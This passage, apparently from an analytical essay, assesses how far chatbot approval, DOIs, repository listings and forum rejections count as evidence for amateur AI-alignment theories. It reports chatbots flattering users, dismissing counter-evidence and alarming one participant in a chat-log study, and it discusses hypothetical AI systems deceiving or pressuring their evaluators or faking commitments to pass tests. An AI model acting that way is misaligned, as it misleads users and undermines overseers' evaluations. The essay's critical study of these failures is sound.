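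The simplest control for a revision experiment is to review the unedited paper again as many times as the edited one, as Hatzel and colleagues did. Li and colleagues did not use this control when they reported gains of 0.26 to 0.43 points after one revision. Every reviewer had scored the human-written papers in that comparison below 6, and papers chosen for low scores tend to score higher the next time even if nobody changes them.

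Experts could also compare the two versions without knowing which is the revision. Hatzel and colleagues call human review of the edited papers the best test of whether the edits helped, but did not run it. A cheaper substitute is to score both versions with another company's model that was not used in the revision. If that model doesn't score the revision higher, the revision probably suited only the first model, but a higher score may still reflect a bias that both models share.

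Testing papers with a deliberately broken step would give a more direct answer. Researchers could put a sound paper and its broken copy through the same revision process, then check whether the step was still broken. Suppose the sound paper rises from 5.0 to 5.5 and the broken copy from 4.6 to 5.1, with the error still in place. The gap between them is still 0.4, so the reviewer is no better at telling them apart. If the revision repairs the broken step, the copy's higher score reflects a real improvement.

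For conceptual arguments, where people may disagree about what counts as a broken step, experts could write down their objections to the first draft, keep them from both the author and the model, and count how many still apply after the revision. The model can't have tailored the paper to objections it wasn't shown, so a drop in that number would be good evidence that the argument itself had improved.

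## Case reports: alignment papers with DOIs and AI endorsements

Some authors who develop a theory with a chatbot deposit the paper in a public repository and cite it by its DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent reference number. Journal articles have DOIs in the same format, so a reader can easily mistake the number for a sign that someone has reviewed the paper.

### What a DOI certifies

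Zenodo, a free repository at the physics laboratory CERN, accepts non-military research from anyone in any field. An author uploads a file and enters a title, a description and the authors' names. Zenodo's help page *What is a DOI* explains that the site registers a DOI for every upload by default and adds the record's details to a global registry. Registration takes seconds. Authors can also reserve a DOI and print it in the paper before publishing, so the engineer's paper could display one on its first page before anyone else had read it.

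A DOI gives readers a permanent link to a record, but it isn't evidence that the contents are sound or that the author still believes them. On the Zenodo page of an alignment paper from June 2025, the author now warns that the mathematics is not validated and asks readers not to cite the paper for technical claims, yet the paper still has its DOI. For the first 30 days, depositors can replace the files or delete the record without asking anyone, according to OpenAIRE's *Zenodo introduces a new way to manage and correct published records*.

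Zenodo "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions", according to *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, and leaves that job to peer reviewers and expert communities. It screens for spam with an automated classifier and human moderators, but *How does Zenodo deal with spam?* acknowledges that the moderators are not experts in the subjects they see. *What can I do to avoid spam detection?* advises uploaders to register with an institutional email address, choose a specific title, give full names and affiliations, and link the upload to related research. These details help to distinguish researchers from advertisers, but they don't show whether a paper's argument is sound.

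Zenodo also bans AI-generated papers that have no human research behind them. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* lists warning signs such as core ideas taken from AI output, invented references and speculation presented as established fact. The engineer's paper could easily break these rules. But a moderator who doesn't know the field may be unable to tell, so the fact that a paper is still on the site is weak evidence that it complies. Zenodo expects authors to disclose substantial AI use, but it doesn't remove papers just because they fail to do so.

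Suppose 98% of sound alignment papers and 90% of unsound ones stay on Zenodo (these figures are invented). A working DOI then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. If 1% of alignment papers are sound, a working DOI raises the probability that a given paper is sound from 1% to 1.1%.

Elsevier's preprint site SSRN checks more. According to *How has research integrity impacted preprints on SSRN?*, its integrity team looks for problems such as plagiarism, falsified data, undisclosed AI use and AI systems listed as authors, and rejects suspicious papers. A paper that passes is somewhat less likely to be dishonest, but SSRN doesn't peer review preprints. SSRN papers get DOIs too, but *Is SSRN a publisher?* says that posting a paper there "does not make it Accepted or Published".

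PhilPapers, an index and archive for philosophy, gives papers permanent links and asks for work of "professional quality". By default, its search results and listings show only works with professional status. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a professional author as someone with a doctorate in philosophy or an article in one of the most popular journals on its list, and software checks this. An outsider's paper can therefore be in the archive but not appear in an ordinary search. The filter uses the author's record, which is some evidence about the paper, but doesn't assess the argument. PhilSci-Archive, which covers philosophy of science, goes further, and since June 2026 has required newcomers from outside universities and research institutions to find an endorser.

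A reader learns more from a journal's name than from any of these checks. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) describes the name as "evidence about evidence", because it shows that several experts examined the article and thought it worth publishing. The experts can be wrong, and they often disagree, but they have read the argument. This evidence comes from the journal, and the DOI only helps the reader find the page.

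### From a deposit to apparent acceptance

Once a paper has a DOI, it can collect further signs of acceptance without passing a reviewer. The steps themselves are partly documented, but their effect on readers is mostly a guess:

| Step | Documented | Only suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Zenodo gives every upload a DOI by default | Readers take the DOI for a sign of review |
| Formal layout | Authors use language models to supply academic structure | The layout makes readers trust a theory more |
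| Index listing | Indexes collect repository records automatically | Readers take the listing for acceptance |
| Links to the author's other deposits | Some records contain such links | Readers count the links as outside support |
| Retrieval by chatbots | Chatbots repeated an invented disease from blogs and preprints | Chatbots do the same with alignment theories |

Automatic listing is the easiest step to confirm. In November 2025, OpenAlex (2025), a free index of research, added 190 million works from thousands of repositories and from DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs. OpenAlex now creates entries directly from repositories' descriptions. *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* (OpenAlex, 2026) reports corrections to 44 million works, many of which had shown the wrong source or none. An entry in such an index shows that software found a record, but the entry's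 details may be wrong.

But a listing doesn't guarantee readers. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that the works added in 2025 have poorer descriptions and that OpenAlex hides them unless users choose to include them. Zenodo can also hide uploads from search engines if it hasn't yet approved the user, so a newcomer's paper may stay fairly obscure.

Other services also collect records without judging the papers. *How I Verified That My Zenodo Preprint Was Indexed by BASE* reports that BASE, a large academic search engine, listed the preprint's details although the writer had not submitted them there. Google Scholar's *Publisher Support* includes preprints, technical reports and peer-reviewed papers in the material it indexes. According to *How do Google and Google Scholar find, index and update content on SSRN?*, Google Scholar may take six to nine months or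 longer to update its listing after an author withdraws a paper from SSRN.

The best evidence about chatbots comes from medicine. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania. She mentioned it in blogs and posted preprints about it under the name of a fictitious scientist at a fictitious university. The text stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. She told Feltman in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots still suggested bixonimania to someone with pink eyelids and a lot of screen time, once they had ruled out more common conditions. A peer-reviewed paper then cited it as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible.

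The same could happen with an alignment theory. The engineer might ask a chatbot whether other researchers support the theory, and the chatbot might search the web, find the engineer's own deposit and cite it as existing literature, so that it looks like a second source. But Osmanovic Thunström used a made-up medical word, so a search for it would find little except her own pages. There are thousands of better-known alignment papers, and a chatbot may never retrieve the engineer's.

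### A search for weaknesses that ran out

The following cases are useful for comparing what each author offered as support with what a reader would need to know. They come from public posts and websites, so they can't show how common the pattern is. Someone who drops a theory after a chatbot's review raises a good objection won't deposit a paper about it. The cases also can't show that a theory is false, since forums can reject sound arguments and readers can ignore them.

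One author thought about rogue AI for more than ten years before writing a paper on it with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The paper proposes a system that can't judge its own performance without human evaluation. The author argues that a more intelligent system would understand this dependence better, so it would become more aligned as it became more capable. The author also argues that the system could never safely reduce humanity, because it would never know the upper limit of what people might achieve.

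The author credits Claude with the terminology and academic structure, and says they reached the idea that alignment grows with ability together. The author writes that the core ideas and direction were human. As support, the author offered a Zenodo DOI and an account of the search for flaws. The author listed several flaws, including the lack of a safe way to control the system in its early stages, and added that even Claude had run out of ideas for others.

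The author asked for help here and did not present Claude's silence as proof. A reader might still count the silence in the theory's favour. If Claude would report a fatal objection in only 24% of reviews, as in the earlier invented example, the formula for a clean report gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

One serious objection is that a system that needs good evaluations from people could obtain them by deceiving the evaluators, putting pressure on them or choosing who gets to evaluate. A clearer understanding of its dependence might make it better at all three. The paper's rule that only humans may judge doesn't prevent this, because humans would still be judging. The author would need to explain why the system would want accurate evaluations instead of favourable ones.

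No independent reader raised this objection or any other. LessWrong rejected the submission, partly because it didn't address earlier discussion of the subject. On the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), the post had a score of −3 and no comments. The author had asked people with more expertise to find what was missing, but received no criticism that could improve the paper.

### Dates, deposits and derivations

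Another author's specification for AI behaviour runs to 568 derivation steps. It starts from five axioms, including that something exists and that nothing can both be and not be at the same time. The author uses these to derive a theorem that coherence is necessary for lasting existence, and then argues that an AI cannot be both maximally capable and maximally misaligned, because a conscious system that chose to be incoherent would damage its own model of the world and so become less capable.

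The author doesn't say whether a language model helped. LessWrong's moderators rejected the submission under the site's rule against AI-written or AI-edited work, but their judgement doesn't prove how the author wrote the text. The case is relevant because the support is so varied: a DOI, a copyright registration, a second framework that reaches the same result, and a timestamp on the Bitcoin blockchain.

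The timestamp uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code. The author anchored the hash on the blockchain on 12 April 2026 and can therefore prove that this exact file existed by then. That would help in a dispute about who had the idea first. A false theorem can have an equally good timestamp, so the timestamp's likelihood ratio for soundness is 1.

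The number of steps is also poor evidence of rigour. If each of 568 steps had an independent 99% chance of being valid, the chance that all of them were valid would be

0.99⁵⁶⁸ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3%. At 99.9% per step it would be 57%. This calculation is too harsh if the safety argument doesn't need every step. The author's summary of the critical chain names fewer than 20, and at 99% each their combined chance is about 84%. A few doubtful steps would matter far more than the total.

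The author names some of the doubtful steps, which makes the theory easier to assess than most. A later step defines value as whatever sustains an entity's functional identity. People sometimes knowingly give up their lives for others, which looks like a counterexample. The author could reply that a person's identity includes their commitments, but a definition that flexible would rule out much less behaviour.

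The safety claim has a further gap, because a system could be consistent, capable and long-lived without caring about people. "Coherence" has to include ethical concern to exclude such a system, and the author admits that this part of the argument depends on a particular definition of ethics. Checking the 568 steps in Lean wouldn't show whether that definition captures what people mean by ethics.

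The second framework is weaker support than it might appear, because it is in the same paper as the first and whoever wrote it could know which conclusion it had to reach. The author calls the two independent because one starts from axioms and the other from observations about physical things, but two researchers who arrived at the theorem separately would be better evidence. On the EA Forum, the post had a score of −3 and no comments, so nobody there had answered the author's request to break the argument.

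A third theory, the Reflective Alignment Architecture, has even more records. Its author links to three Zenodo deposits (two of them labelled as intellectual property timestamps), an SSRN preprint, a Hugging Face model card and a GitHub project page. All six belong to the author's own project, so they count as a single source.

The theory should be easier to test than the 568 steps. It treats a gap between two paths of reasoning inside an AI system as a sign of instability. Researchers could measure that gap in a set of models, predict which ones would change their moral judgements under pressure, and then check those predictions. The post describes a diagnostic instrument but gives no measurements from a model and quotes no outside assessment. It also doesn't mention AI assistance, so any contribution from a chatbot is unknown.

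### Chatbots as collaborators and referees

The website for *The Cortex Protocol Papers* (2026) offers agreement among AI systems as support, whereas the two earlier cases in which an AI system's role is unclear offer records. The site credits the papers to Claude, Grok, Gemini and a human, and presents the three AI systems' convergence on the same structures as "itself evidence for the thesis" that people discover alignment rather than impose it. Eight of the ten papers on the page are dated between 5 and 8 February 2026.

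Models from different companies share many errors, so their agreement would be limited evidence even if each had worked alone. These models did not work alone, since the website describes the papers as the product of a collaboration, and a model that has read another's argument can agree simply by continuing it. A fairer test would give each model the original problem in a new session, without the others' answers or the human's view, and have someone else compare the results. A second run should start from the opposite thesis. If the models agreed on that too, their agreement would be worthless as evidence.

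One of the papers is presented as containing six independent proofs that alignment is physics. A single valid proof would establish a theorem, so the other five would not make it more certain. Several arguments that are each only suggestive can together strengthen a claim, but a reader then has to check how independent they are. The page includes no quotes from readers outside the collaboration.

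*What a Beijing Screenwriter and Several AIs Found While Studying AI Safety* (2026) also relied on several models and describes the process more fully. Work on a science fiction novel led to a philosophical framework that, the author writes, several AI systems "independently assessed" as internally consistent. The author then wrote 57 papers with AI help in about two and a half months and posted them all on Zenodo. For some papers, seven or eight models discussed a question and converged towards conclusions that the author thought might be correct.

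The author did not accept everything the models produced, and reports often finding logical gaps and other errors in their work. But if the discussion continues until the models approach a conclusion the author already finds plausible, their final agreement partly reflects the author's own judgement. Internal consistency is also a modest standard, because fiction can meet it, and the framework began as the setting for a novel.

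The alignment claim in one of these papers is that an AI which truly understood harm to others as damage to itself would need no external rules. This resembles the earlier claim that understanding human values leads a system to share them. A critic could answer that understanding what hurts people is also useful for hurting them. To meet that objection, the author would have to show why harming a person damages the AI itself. Several models' agreement that the framework is consistent does not show this.

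The author has proposed training a small model on carefully selected Chinese and English text and comparing its abilities with those of a model twice its size. The experiment had not begun when the author described it in May 2026. Even a clear success would support a claim about the quality of training data but would not test the claim about understanding and harm, because a model can become more capable without becoming less likely to cause harm.

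Automatic records of these papers can also give the wrong impression. On the site Synapse, the index pages for two of the deposits list Claude Sonnet as second author and display the name of a Spanish university, Mondragon Unibertsitatea. The human author, however, reports having no academic background, working through a one-person company and never having left China. The affiliation may come from a matching error, but its source is unclear. One of the pages also recommends papers on "similar clinical questions", although the deposit is about AI alignment, so software evidently added at least some of the text without regard to the subject.

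Zenodo now forbids listing AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. An apparently older version of *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?* has no such rule, so an author could have listed Claude in good faith. Listing Claude as an author indicates that Claude helped write the paper, so Claude's approval of it would be an author's opinion of their own work.

*Why the First Step Cannot Be the Last* (2026), another of the 57 papers, is, according to its record, a supplement to the same author's main philosophical paper. The link is accurate and helps readers find the foundation of the argument, and is misleading only if someone counts it as support from another researcher. The author openly says that the papers had some views and downloads, but that no reader had written to discuss them.

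### A chatbot that agreed with the warning

In another case, an author built a framework for judging superior intelligence, with nine versions that restated its central idea at different scales. A LessWrong moderator warned that the work might be the result of sycophancy. The author showed this warning to a chatbot, which replied that the suspicion was reasonable and that the framework was probably far too elaborate.

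This advice is better than more praise would have been, but it's hard to say how much the chatbot's agreement adds to the moderator's warning. The chatbot had reviewed the framework fairly sympathetically the day before. Now it was responding to a critical letter and an author who took the letter seriously. A model that follows the latest strong opinion would respond this way whether or not the opinion was correct. The chatbot acknowledged part of this problem, writing that how hard it pushed back depended partly on how the author asked.

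The author could test this by submitting the framework in two new sessions, one with the real warning and one with an invented letter of equal length in which a moderator praised the work. If the chatbot endorsed both letters, the author would learn nothing from its endorsement of the warning. The author could also run a third session with no letter to see what the chatbot concluded from the framework alone.

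The reply also contained an objection that doesn't depend on the chatbot's reliability. The author had found that a completely different set of founding virtues could replace the original ones without changing the rest of the framework. The chatbot's objection was that the elaborate structure therefore did little to support the conclusions. Anyone can check this by making the substitution. If the rest of the framework stays the same, it can't be evidence for one set of virtues over another.

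The chatbot suggested condensing the nine versions into one short document and trying to write the strongest case against the central claim. Both steps would make the theory easier for a person to assess. The author was unsure what to conclude and expected to write a fifth revision of all nine.

### Disclosure without endorsement

*Alignment by Identity Beyond Constraint* also used AI systems extensively, for drafting, revision and criticism, but treats them differently. Its opening note names seven models, states that they are not authors and gives the human author full responsibility for the claims, without quoting any model's opinion of the paper. The paper calls itself a theoretical contribution, and its practical conclusion is conditional: if developers can't build and verify certain commitments, they should not deploy AI systems capable of taking control of open-ended human affairs.

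The author discloses that Claude and Gemini models helped revise the paper, so readers can discount later praise from either family. They also offer no AI verdict as support, so readers don't have to worry about hidden prompts or discarded reviews and can go directly to the argument.

The argument still needs checking. The paper's main claim is that rules, monitoring and other external constraints become unstable as AI systems grow more capable, because a capable system can learn to satisfy the rules without sharing their purpose. The author proposes building commitments into the system's identity instead. Such a system would see itself as a product of human civilisation, with no right to rule over it.

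A comparison in the paper makes this proposal look stronger than it is. The author rates the new framework and five other approaches on four problems. The new framework gets a plain "Yes" on all four, and the others get none. But for two of the problems, the author's notes define the new framework's success by naming its own proposed methods. On a third, "Yes" means only that the framework treats the problem as a research target. A reader who saw only the ratings might think the framework had solved problems the author has only named or proposed ways to address.

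The more serious difficulty is that the author's objection to external rules also applies to an identity, since a system that can imitate obedience can presumably imitate humility about its origins. The author recognises that early systems might learn to profess these commitments while passing on the opposite to their successors, and answers that developers must train and evaluate systems for the commitments. But training and evaluation are among the external methods that the author considers unstable, so the author still has to explain how developers could tell a system that holds the commitments from one that has learned to pass the tests.

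## Records from chat logs, forums and archives

Individual cases show how an author comes to rely on a chatbot's approval, but not how often chatbots give it or how many of the resulting theories are sound. Collections of chat logs, forum moderators' decisions and an archive's new submission rules provide some evidence on both questions.

### Conversations that went wrong

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some answered a public survey, others came through a support group, and journalists referred a few. Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories. One participant believed they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the chatbot compared them to geniuses.

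The researchers read samples of the logs and defined 28 codes, each for one kind of message. Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each message fitted each code, from 0 to 10, with a cut-off of 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest. By this measure, the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages and dismissed counter-evidence in 2.7%. Both figures are averages across participants, so the longest log, with almost a third of all the messages, does not count for more than any other.

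Neither figure is precise. Human annotators checked 20 messages for each code. Gemini had flagged 13 of the 20 for grand significance, and a majority of annotators agreed with only four of those flags. If that proportion held throughout, the true rate would be about 12%, though with so few messages it could be anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. For dismissed counter-evidence, no message in the check reached the final cut-off, so the check can't show whether 2.7% is right.

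The 2.7% is also easy to misread. A chatbot can dismiss counter-evidence only when there is some, and none of the 28 codes counts how often users raised an objection, so the share of objections that chatbots dismissed is unknown. In one discussion about whether AI is sentient, a participant gave the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the participant that they were in danger for having discovered something others wanted to suppress.

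Even a low rate of praise adds up over a long conversation. If 12% of replies attribute grand significance to the user's ideas, and replies are independent, the chance of at least one such reply in 50 is

1 − 0.88⁵⁰ ≈ 0.998

If each reply has a 5% chance of containing praise, the chance of at least one such reply in about 50 is 92%. Praise probably comes in clusters, which would lower this figure, but an author who has talked with a chatbot for weeks will usually have something flattering to quote.

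The choice of participants limits what the study can show about reviews. Every participant reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the rates describe conversations already known to have gone badly. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the rate at which chatbots praise people whose ideas are sound, but the study has no such group. Most of the chats (81%) were with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 11.8% were with GPT-5. GPT-5 was still sycophantic, but the researchers had too little data to compare the two models.

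### The moderators' queue

Forum records include people with many kinds of theories, not only those who later report harm. LessWrong's moderators review every new user's first submission before it appears. In July 2025, the moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were saying they had discovered an emergent, recursive process while talking to a chatbot. A colleague then counted an average of about eight a day for the previous month, up from less than one.

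Raemon found the lower number puzzling. The moderators had about 30 new users to process each morning, and Raemon thought they rejected more than half, probably more than three quarters (over 22 users), for low-quality machine-written text. Raemon suggested that the larger figure might combine different kinds of users, and that submissions piled up when moderators put off an unpleasant job. These counts are good evidence of a sharp rise, but not of its exact size.

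They also represent the internet as a whole poorly, because chatbots recommend posting on LessWrong. Another user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post this kind of material, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions.

Other communities have similar complaints. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* describes 15 to 20 posts a day on the Effective Altruism Forum, mostly by new users. The writer wanted to give real newcomers a chance but found that long, complicated posts from new accounts were usually written by AI. Even on r/accelerate, a pro-AI community on Reddit, moderators quietly banned users who believed they had made "some sort of incredible discovery", according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*.

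About eight months after the first count, Raemon reported fewer stories of awakened chatbots and more submissions that looked like machine learning research. The submitters often said they were not experts but had made a reasonable effort to check the work. The experiments sounded plausible at a glance, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple were legitimate. If a careful reading takes an hour, 30 submissions a day would require 30 hours of expert time.

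### The recommended reality checks

LessWrong's two guidance posts are meant to help authors before they reach the queue. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, written at Raemon's request, recommends writing the idea up without a model's help, reducing it to a few sentences and showing it to other people. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* sets out three steps. First, the author gets a review from a model that hasn't seen the project. Second, the author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, registers its predictions publicly and runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. Only then should the author publish a short account, with links to the review, the registered predictions and the data.

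Experiments support some parts of this advice better than others:

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Use a new account, or switch off memory | Experiments found more flattery with memory profiles for three of five models |
| Don't present the work as your own | Experiments found less agreement and more criticism when the user was not the author, though not on alignment papers |
| Ask specific questions about validity, novelty and mathematics | Indirect: detailed instructions raised detection rates, but with different prompts |
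| Decide in advance how much weight the answer deserves | Reasoning only |
| Don't take a critical review back to the old chatbot | Reasoning only |
| Register predictions and test them | Standard practice for empirical claims, but of little use for purely conceptual ones |
| Link to the model's review and invite others to repeat it | Reasoning only |

The last recommendation, that readers run the same prompt in a new session, deserves more attention than it gets. The author could not have picked the resulting review from a larger set. If ten readers do this and report every result, the author's discarded reviews no longer matter much.

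The experimental step drew the most criticism. A commenter objected that plenty of good science, such as a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one, has no hypothesis or experiment. The post's writer largely agreed but feared that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. The commenter suggested asking instead whether authors know the state of the art in their field and have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Those questions suit alignment theories better, because the engineer can't safely test whether an advanced AI would resist shutdown but can find out what others have argued about it and answer their objections.

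### Filtering by origin

LessWrong previously allowed some machine assistance but told authors to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. It also suggested spending at least one minute on every 50 words. In practice the moderators treated these rules as a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently for new users and very inconsistently for established ones.

The March 2026 update, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, requires authors to put machine-written text in labelled blocks. This includes machine-written text that a person has edited and human text that a model has substantially revised. Authors don't have to label light edits, or arguments they developed with a model but wrote up in their own words. Detection software automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, and this now applies to established users too. Posts by new users that consist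 mostly of labelled blocks will probably also be rejected.

The engineer could therefore develop a theory with a chatbot and still post it, as long as the engineer wrote the prose. The moderators' stated reason is that readers want to know what the author believes and to be able to ask why. Someone who posts a sentence they didn't write may discover, when challenged, that they aren't confident in it.

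Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates rough drafts, has Gemini turn them into prose, and then edits the result. He objected that the policy seemed to require labels on several popular posts, and that readers would take the labels to mean the text was worthless. The moderators answered that those posts were fine and had scored zero on their detector. They were less willing to let authors in general decide whether they stood behind machine-written text, because even experienced users had often judged this wrongly.

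The main objection to filtering arguments by origin is that an argument's source doesn't make it valid or invalid. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* accepts this in an addendum, which defends the use of language models in science and rejects dismissing a result just because a model was involved. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that one person can write up a chatbot's faulty reasoning in their own words, while another checks and revises machine-written text until it is excellent. A rule based on who drafted the text would catch only the second person.

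Moderators and readers mostly respond that they have limited attention. According to *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a paper written with a chatbot reads the same whether its idea is valuable or worthless, so people who have read dozens of worthless ones stop reading at the first signs of chatbot prose. Explaining how carefully one used the chatbot doesn't help, because the bad papers contain similar explanations.

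Both sides can be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 theories, and its readers have time for 200:

| | Theories | Sound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| In machine-written prose | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| In the author's own prose | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% |

Readers who choose 200 theories at random will find between three and four sound ones on average. If they read only those written in the author's own prose, they will find ten, so filtering by origin is a sensible use of their time. But the filter also discards eight of the 18 sound theories without anyone considering their arguments.

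The filter works less well if authors learn to hide a model's style, and it may already be a weaker sign of quality than moderators would like. In the discussion of Raemon's later report, one commenter argued that the site needed a measure of quality instead, then posted a machine-written version of the same comment as an improvement. Other readers found that this version had less content. After a closer look, the commenter agreed and accepted that identifying machine-written text was useful for now. This is only one case, but it shows how an author can approve a fluent text without noticing what the model has removed.

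The EA Forum (2026) chose a milder rule. It first asked authors to disclose machine-written text. Some added needless disclosures, while others posted low-effort machine-written work and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since July 2026, software has labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, and readers decide for themselves how to treat them. Moderators can also make low-quality posts less visible. The labels warn readers before they start reading a post, but readers who skip every labelled post are filtering by origin too.

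None of these rules gives rejected authors an explanation of what is wrong with their theory, which may be what they need most. *Issue with AI alignment*, by someone whom LessWrong had turned away, asks critics to explain the problem in terms the writer can understand. The writer adds that a personal blog would not help because the purpose of posting was to get feedback. Several authors in the case reports also asked for criticism and received no comments. A language model may be the only reviewer available to people in this position. Its review may be better than nothing for the author, but the lack of other reviewers doesn't make its approval stronger evidence for anyone else.

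### SocArXiv's pause on AI papers

SocArXiv, a free archive for social science, faced a similar shortage of attention. In November 2025 it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months. Cohen, its director, explains that the pause covered papers that tested or proposed AI models and theories about the future of AI. Moderators still accepted some empirical research on AI in society. The pause was meant to relieve the moderators, encourage authors to find other outlets and allow time to write a policy.

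The policy that followed is meant to keep out fraudulent work and reduce machine-generated text without requiring too much time on each paper. Cohen also mentions the many independent researchers who want to meet scholarly standards but need guidance. Unlike the two forums, SocArXiv insists on human judgement rather than deferring to automated systems. It accepts that the results will not be perfectly consistent and allows appeals.

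### Rejections and the base rate

It is tempting to read the base rate straight from these records. If moderators turn away three quarters of new users, perhaps three quarters of their theories are unsound. But moderators decide whether to publish a post, usually without settling whether its argument is right. The share of submissions that is sound depends on two further numbers:

base rate = accepted share × share of accepted posts that are sound + rejected share × share of rejected posts that are sound

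Suppose moderators reject 75% of submissions. If, to use invented shares, 4% of the accepted posts and none of the rejected ones are sound, the base rate of sound submissions is 1%. If the shares are 20% and 2%, it is 6.5%. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine the base rate. Raemon's estimate also covered all new users, not only those with alignment theories. The records are consistent with the view that most such theories fail, but they don't supply a base rate to use in the calculation.

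Moderators can reject a post for reasons that reveal little about its argument. A mid-2025 snapshot of LessWrong's *Moderation Log* lists ten rejected posts, several of which propose new frameworks for AI. The moderators rejected seven for relying on a language model and one because they could not tell whether a person had written it. They marked the other two as difficult to evaluate, with possible warning signs. None of the ten labels identifies a false claim or a faulty step in the reasoning.

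Some of the site's other standard reasons for rejection concern a post's reasoning. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which introduced the public list, includes one for inferences that don't seem to follow from their premises. Others cover posts that ignore earlier discussion or take too long to reach the point, which a sound paper can also do. The moderators published the list partly so that others could catch their mistakes. They call their own judgement fallible, say they often disagree, and invite authors to contest decisions.

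Surprisingly, the moderators also rejected a comment from someone who had taught a course on AI safety and alignment at Princeton and was offering to share the materials. The log doesn't include a reason, but the case is a warning against assuming that every rejected comment came from a confused amateur.

A rejection is still some evidence against a theory if moderators reject unsound work more often than sound work. Suppose they turn away 95% of unsound theories and 70% of sound ones, because many sound ones are also in machine-written prose. A rejection then multiplies the odds that a theory is sound by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers the probability from a base rate of 1% to about 0.7%. SocArXiv's pause provided even less evidence. If an archive turns away every theory about the future of AI, the likelihood ratio of a rejection is 1.

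Researchers could estimate the missing share from LessWrong's public list. They could mix a random sample of rejected alignment posts with accepted ones, rewrite them all in the same plain style and have experts judge the arguments without knowing which posts were rejected. If the experts found no sound theory among 100 rejected posts, the true share would probably be below 3%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 rejected posts, again with no sound theory among them. The estimate would still leave out theories that nobody submitted.
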